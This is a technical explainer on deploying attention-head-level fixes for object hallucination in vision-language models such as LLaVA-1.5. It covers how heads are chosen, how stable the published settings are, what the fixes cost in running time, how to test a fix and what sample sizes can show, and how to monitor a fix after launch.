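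Nobody appears to have moved a list of caption hallucination heads between models in this way. LLaVA-1.5-7B and the Vicuna-based LLaVA-1.6-7B would be a good pair because they have the same base and the 20 heads for LLaVA-1.5-7B are already known. A test could apply the fix in LLaVA-1.6 to those 20 heads, to heads found by a new search in LLaVA-1.6, and to layer-matched random heads as a control. Comparing the results would show how much of the effect the LLaVA-1.5 heads produce and how much requires a new search.

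## What should be checked before a head-level fix is deployed?

Anyone deploying a head-level fix has to decide how much of the published search to repeat. That depends on the type of fix, because each type assumes that something different stays stable.

| Strategy | What has to stay the same | What to redo after a change | Cost while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of heads | The heads' numbers and their effect on every request | The search for heads and the strength of the fix | Almost none for muting or rescaling |
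| Heads chosen at each token | The rule that picks the heads, and its settings | Layer range, thresholds, number of heads, strength | From almost none to more than double the time |
| Fine-tuned heads | The heads' numbers and role | The search and the training | None, or very little |

### Using one list for every request

Making a fixed list of heads requires a search, and the kind that needs the least compute only records attention. *MaskCD* (2025) ran 500 random COCO photographs with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail" and counted how often each head's attention to the image passed a threshold. The list includes every head that passed at least once, so its length depends on the threshold.

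That search takes 500 captions. Removing each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads in turn and replaying 1,000 captions takes about a million runs of the model, but it measures each head's effect on the answer. As a compromise, Sandhu and colleagues removed only the top heads in an attention ranking.

Besides the list of heads, a fix may also include vectors that are tied to the model. *CAI* (2025) compares caption requests with other requests to find the heads that react most to being asked for a caption. At run time it adds a precomputed vector to each of these heads' outputs. This takes almost no compute, but each vector only makes sense in the output space of the head it came from, so a new base language model would make the vectors useless along with the list.

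### Choosing heads at each token

Choosing heads during generation, as SPIN does, avoids relying on a fixed list. Evidence that the relevant heads vary from image to image supports this approach, but the operator still has to calibrate the selection rule.

Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, strengthen two groups of heads in models that reason at length before they answer. Perception heads are early-layer heads whose image-attention share is above one threshold, and reasoning heads are later-layer heads whose share is below another. The groups can change at every token, but the operator sets two layer boundaries, two thresholds and two strengths for each model.

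Two of the tested models, Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision, are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They had the same best layer boundaries, but the threshold for perception heads was 0.22 for Ocean-R1 and 0.30 for R1-Onevision, so further training of one base model was enough to change a setting. The best boundaries also varied by task. In Ocean-R1, the best starting layer for reasoning heads was around 2 to 5 on SEED-Bench, a general multiple-choice test, and around 10 on MathVision, a set of competition problems with pictures.

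This method adds 0% to 5% to the running time, because it reads attention weights that the model already computes. Methods that measure a head's effect on the current word add more time. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits each head's output into the part from image tokens and the part from text tokens, then estimates how much each part raises the log probability of the word the model is about to write.

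As an invented example, suppose a head's image part lowers the log probability of the word "bench" by 0.3 and its text part raises it by 0.5. The two effects are opposite, and the image part accounts for 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of their combined size. Among heads whose parts have opposite effects, the method picks those with the smallest such fraction, weakens only their text part, and runs the step again.

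The second run adds most of the delay. LLaVA-1.5-7B took 61.3 milliseconds per token without the fix and 139.2 with it, so a 100-token caption would take 13.9 seconds instead of 6.1. The two runs account for 82% of the time and the effect estimates for 9%. *VIB-Probe* (2026) reduces the delay by repeating a step only when a trained detector finds a high risk of hallucination. The detector uses the outputs of all the heads, so it must be retrained for every new model.

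Cheng and colleagues also tuned their settings to each model and, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, to each type of question. The layer range was 8 to 19 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10 to 24 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 9 to 17 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the setting for the number of heads was 7 on POPE questions with randomly chosen absent objects, 11 on those with popular objects and 9 on the adversarial ones. An operator can't tune by question type, because nobody knows in advance which kind of absent object a user will ask about. The results changed smoothly as the settings varied, so a single compromise setting for all question types would probably keep most of the gain, but the published scores are for the tuned versions.

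Their measurements also bear on SPIN and other rules based on image attention. On POPE questions, a head's image-attention share had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the size of its image part's effect, so attention is a fair guide to how much a head matters, but it didn't predict the direction of the effect. The image part pushed the answer towards "no" in 50.3% of cases overall and 51.5% among the tenth of heads with the highest share. "No" is the right answer to half of the POPE questions, so accurate visual evidence would produce about the same figure. Cheng and colleagues treat such pushes as harmful visual content that attention can't reveal, but these figures don't establish that.

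Some designs need less compute. *CausalLens* adjusts the contributions of visually reliable heads in the middle layers during a single run, and claims negligible overhead. It still depends on the relevant heads being in those layers, which isn't the case in every model.

*See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good baseline for head-level fixes because its method adds little computation and doesn't require choosing heads. When the model is uncertain about a word, the method strengthens the attention of every head in the late layers to the image patches that resemble the current token. This lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object from 56.6% to 43.6% and added 3% to the time per token. The method misses hallucinations that the model is confident about, and its starting layer and uncertainty threshold came from a grid search. Even so, a head-level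 fix that can't outperform it isn't worth the extra calibration.

### Fine-tuning the chosen heads

Fine-tuning does nearly all of its extra computation before deployment. Yang and colleagues trained 30 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B for a few hundred steps, and Sandhu and colleagues trained an adapter on 32 heads. Retrained weights that replace the old ones add no computation at run time, and a small adapter adds very little.

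Training data can affect caption length as well as hallucination. Sandhu and colleagues trained their adapter on short human captions, which probably shortened the model's captions. An operator whose users want detailed descriptions would need to train on descriptions that are detailed and correct.

Training also changes the heads, so the scores used to choose them no longer describe the finished model. It is worth rescoring the heads after training and repeating the random-head control. Retrained weights are harder to switch off than a run-time fix. A service that handles both captions and document questions can apply a run-time fix to captions only, but retrained weights affect every request unless the operator keeps two copies of the model or a detachable adapter.

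### Fast attention code hides the weights

Most servers run attention through optimised code such as FlashAttention, which computes each head's output without storing the full table of attention weights. Research code usually runs the slower "eager" version, which stores the table. Lu and colleagues built their fix into the eager function, and Cheng and colleagues measured their times with eager attention, including the 61.3 milliseconds for the unmodified model. A service that normally uses the fast code could therefore slow down by more than the reported factor of 2.27.

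Whether this matters depends on the fix. Muting a head, rescaling it or adding a fixed vector needs only the head's output, which the fast code provides. Yang and colleagues' adaptive deactivation also needs the amount of attention a head gives to text, and Sandhu and colleagues' controller needs the image-attention share. Both can run the slow code in only the layers that contain listed heads, but 32 heads spread over 19 layers would already require it in more than half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers.

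The operator can also get the image-attention share from the fast code by making a second call with every image token's value set to 1 and every other value set to 0. The head's output is then the sum of its weights on the image, which is the share. This requires an extra attention call in each affected layer but avoids storing the table of attention weights.

### How a fixed list fails without an error message

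A head number is only a position, so a list of heads from one model will run on almost any other without an error. LLaVA-1.5-7B and the Mistral-based LLaVA-1.6-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but their base models are unrelated, so a list of 20 heads from one would switch off what amounts to 20 random heads in the other. Using a paper's head numbers directly has a similar effect if the paper counts from one and the code counts from zero.

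An update that keeps the base model is less risky because the heads probably keep their roles, but the fix's thresholds can become unsuitable. If a new version divides the picture into four times as many tokens and each head gives more of its attention to the image, the share on text might never reach the 0.4 at which adaptive deactivation acts. The fix would then stop working without any obvious sign of failure. In long outputs, the fix can instead act more and more often, because a growing share of attention goes to the model's own earlier words.

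The system prompt can cause the same trouble. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, treat excessive attention to the system prompt as one cause of hallucination and reduce that attention. Many products have a much longer system prompt than the default in research code, which could change how every head distributes its attention. Changes to the attention code are another risk. If a server switches from eager to fast attention, a fix written into the eager function no longer runs, and the model goes back to its old behaviour.

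Caption length also changes how much a fix helps, even if the fix uses no list. The full method of Lei and colleagues, which also penalises words that the model would predict without the picture, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object by 8.2 points at the shorter of two length limits and by 17.0 points at 128 tokens. In InstructBLIP, another open model, it cut the share by 4.8 points at the shorter limit and by only 1.4 at 128 tokens. A result at one length is therefore a poor guide to another, and whether the fix helps more or less at the longer limit depends on the model.

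Switching from yes/no answers to captions is a larger change than it looks, because the head rankings for the two formats were nearly unrelated in the models that Qian and colleagues tested.

Hallucination is also harder to measure on photographs from outside COCO. CHAIR counts only words on its list of COCO's 80 object categories and their synonyms, so it would not count a stethoscope that a model invents in a photograph of a clinic. A fix could look perfect on such pictures while doing nothing. AMBER covers 337 object categories, but only on its own images, so an operator with unusual photographs has to label some of them to test a fix.

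### A test procedure

The following steps cover these risks for one model and one product. All of them apply to fixes that use a fixed list of heads, and steps 1 and 4 to 6 also apply to fixes that choose heads at each token.

1. Write down everything that should stay constant: the model version, system prompt, image size, decoding settings, length limit and attention code. Published descriptions aren't always reliable on this. Cheng and colleagues report identical caption results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with limits of 128 and 512 tokens, so one of the two limits is probably a mistake.
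2. Collect photographs and requests like those of real users, and divide them into two search halves and a test set. All questions about one photograph should go into the same part, or the parts will agree too well.
3. Search for the heads separately in each half and count how many appear on both lists. The count should be far above the overlap of layer-matched random lists. If it isn't, the list is mostly noise, and the operator needs more photographs or a different kind of fix.
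4. Choose the strength of the fix on the search data. Then compare the unmodified model, the chosen heads and at least 20 layer-matched random lists on the test set. At the speed Cheng and colleagues measured for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20 random lists with 500 captions each take about 16 hours on one GPU.
5. Measure hallucination together with coverage, length, general ability and speed.
6. Repeat the test for each answer format that the product uses, including questions without a picture.

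Coverage is essential in step 5 because the easiest way for a model to hallucinate less is to say less. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) switched off 15% of the heads in each layer of LLaVA. Switching off the heads with the highest attention to the image roughly doubled the hallucination rate. Switching off those with the lowest attention reduced it substantially, but also shortened the outputs and lowered F1.

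A good report looks like the CHAIR table of Cheng and colleagues. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%, while the captions mentioned 77.8% of the real objects, compared with 77.3% before, and grew slightly longer. Combined scores can hide the loss of coverage. The overall AMBER score is

AMBER score = (100 − CHAIR + F1) / 2

where F1 comes from the yes/no questions. AMBER's coverage measure, Cover, isn't in the formula, so a fix that made the descriptions very short could raise the score.

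For yes/no questions, an evaluation should report accuracy separately for present and absent objects, to reveal any general shift towards answering "no". For captions, the baselines should include the unmodified model with a shorter length limit, since a limit is easy to apply and also reduces hallucination.

If a fix chooses heads at each token, it is also useful to compare it with a fixed list of the heads it picks most often on the search data. If the fixed list does as well, there is no reason to select heads at run time.

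### How much can 500 captions show?

Many of the published caption results rest on 500 photographs. Yang and colleagues found a hallucinated object in 29.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions after adaptive deactivation, which is 148 out of 500. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n captions is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

0.296 ± 1.96 · √(0.296 · 0.704/500) = 0.296 ± 0.040

The true rate for photographs of this kind is therefore probably between 25.6% and 33.6%. The unmodified model's rate is 51.8%, with an interval of 47.4% to 56.2%, so sampling noise can't explain the improvement.

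Differences between two good fixes are much harder to detect. Suppose one fix leaves hallucinations in 30% of captions and another in 27%, each tested on a different set of 500 photographs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3 ± 5.6 percentage points, so either fix could be better.

Using the same photographs for both helps. Suppose the second fix gives a clean caption for 40 photographs where the first hallucinated, and hallucinates on 25 where the first didn't. The net gain is still 15 captions, or 3 points, but now only the 65 photographs on which the fixes disagree contribute noise:

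1.96 · √(40 + 25 − 15²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.031

The interval shrinks to 3 ± 3.1 points, which just includes zero. An operator needs about 2,000 captions to measure a single rate near 30% to within 2 points. Each answer format needs its own sample, so a product with captions, yes/no answers and text reading needs three samples.

These intervals account only for chance in which photographs ended up in the test, not for error from choosing the fix's strength on those photographs or for changes in what users upload.

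### After the fix goes live

Cheng and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Lei and colleagues all tested their methods on public benchmarks with one or two GPUs. A live service usually processes many requests in one batch, and a fix that chooses heads at each token would need a different set for every request. Their timings don't show how much time this would add. Cheng and colleagues also point out that their method needs access to the model's activations and gradients, so it suits open or self-hosted models and can't run on a closed model behind an API. Any fix that edits particular heads has the same limit unless the company running the closed model applies it.

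The most useful thing to monitor is how often the fix acts, for each listed head and each answer format. Unlike the hallucination rate, this can be measured without labelled photographs. If a head met its threshold on 30% of words during testing and meets it on 2% a month later, the model, the prompt or the users' pictures have changed. The operator could also use this log to detect that a software update had disabled the fix. A fix that mutes heads permanently can't be monitored this way, so its operator has to rerun a small labelled test at regular intervals and after every change to the settings recorded in step 1.
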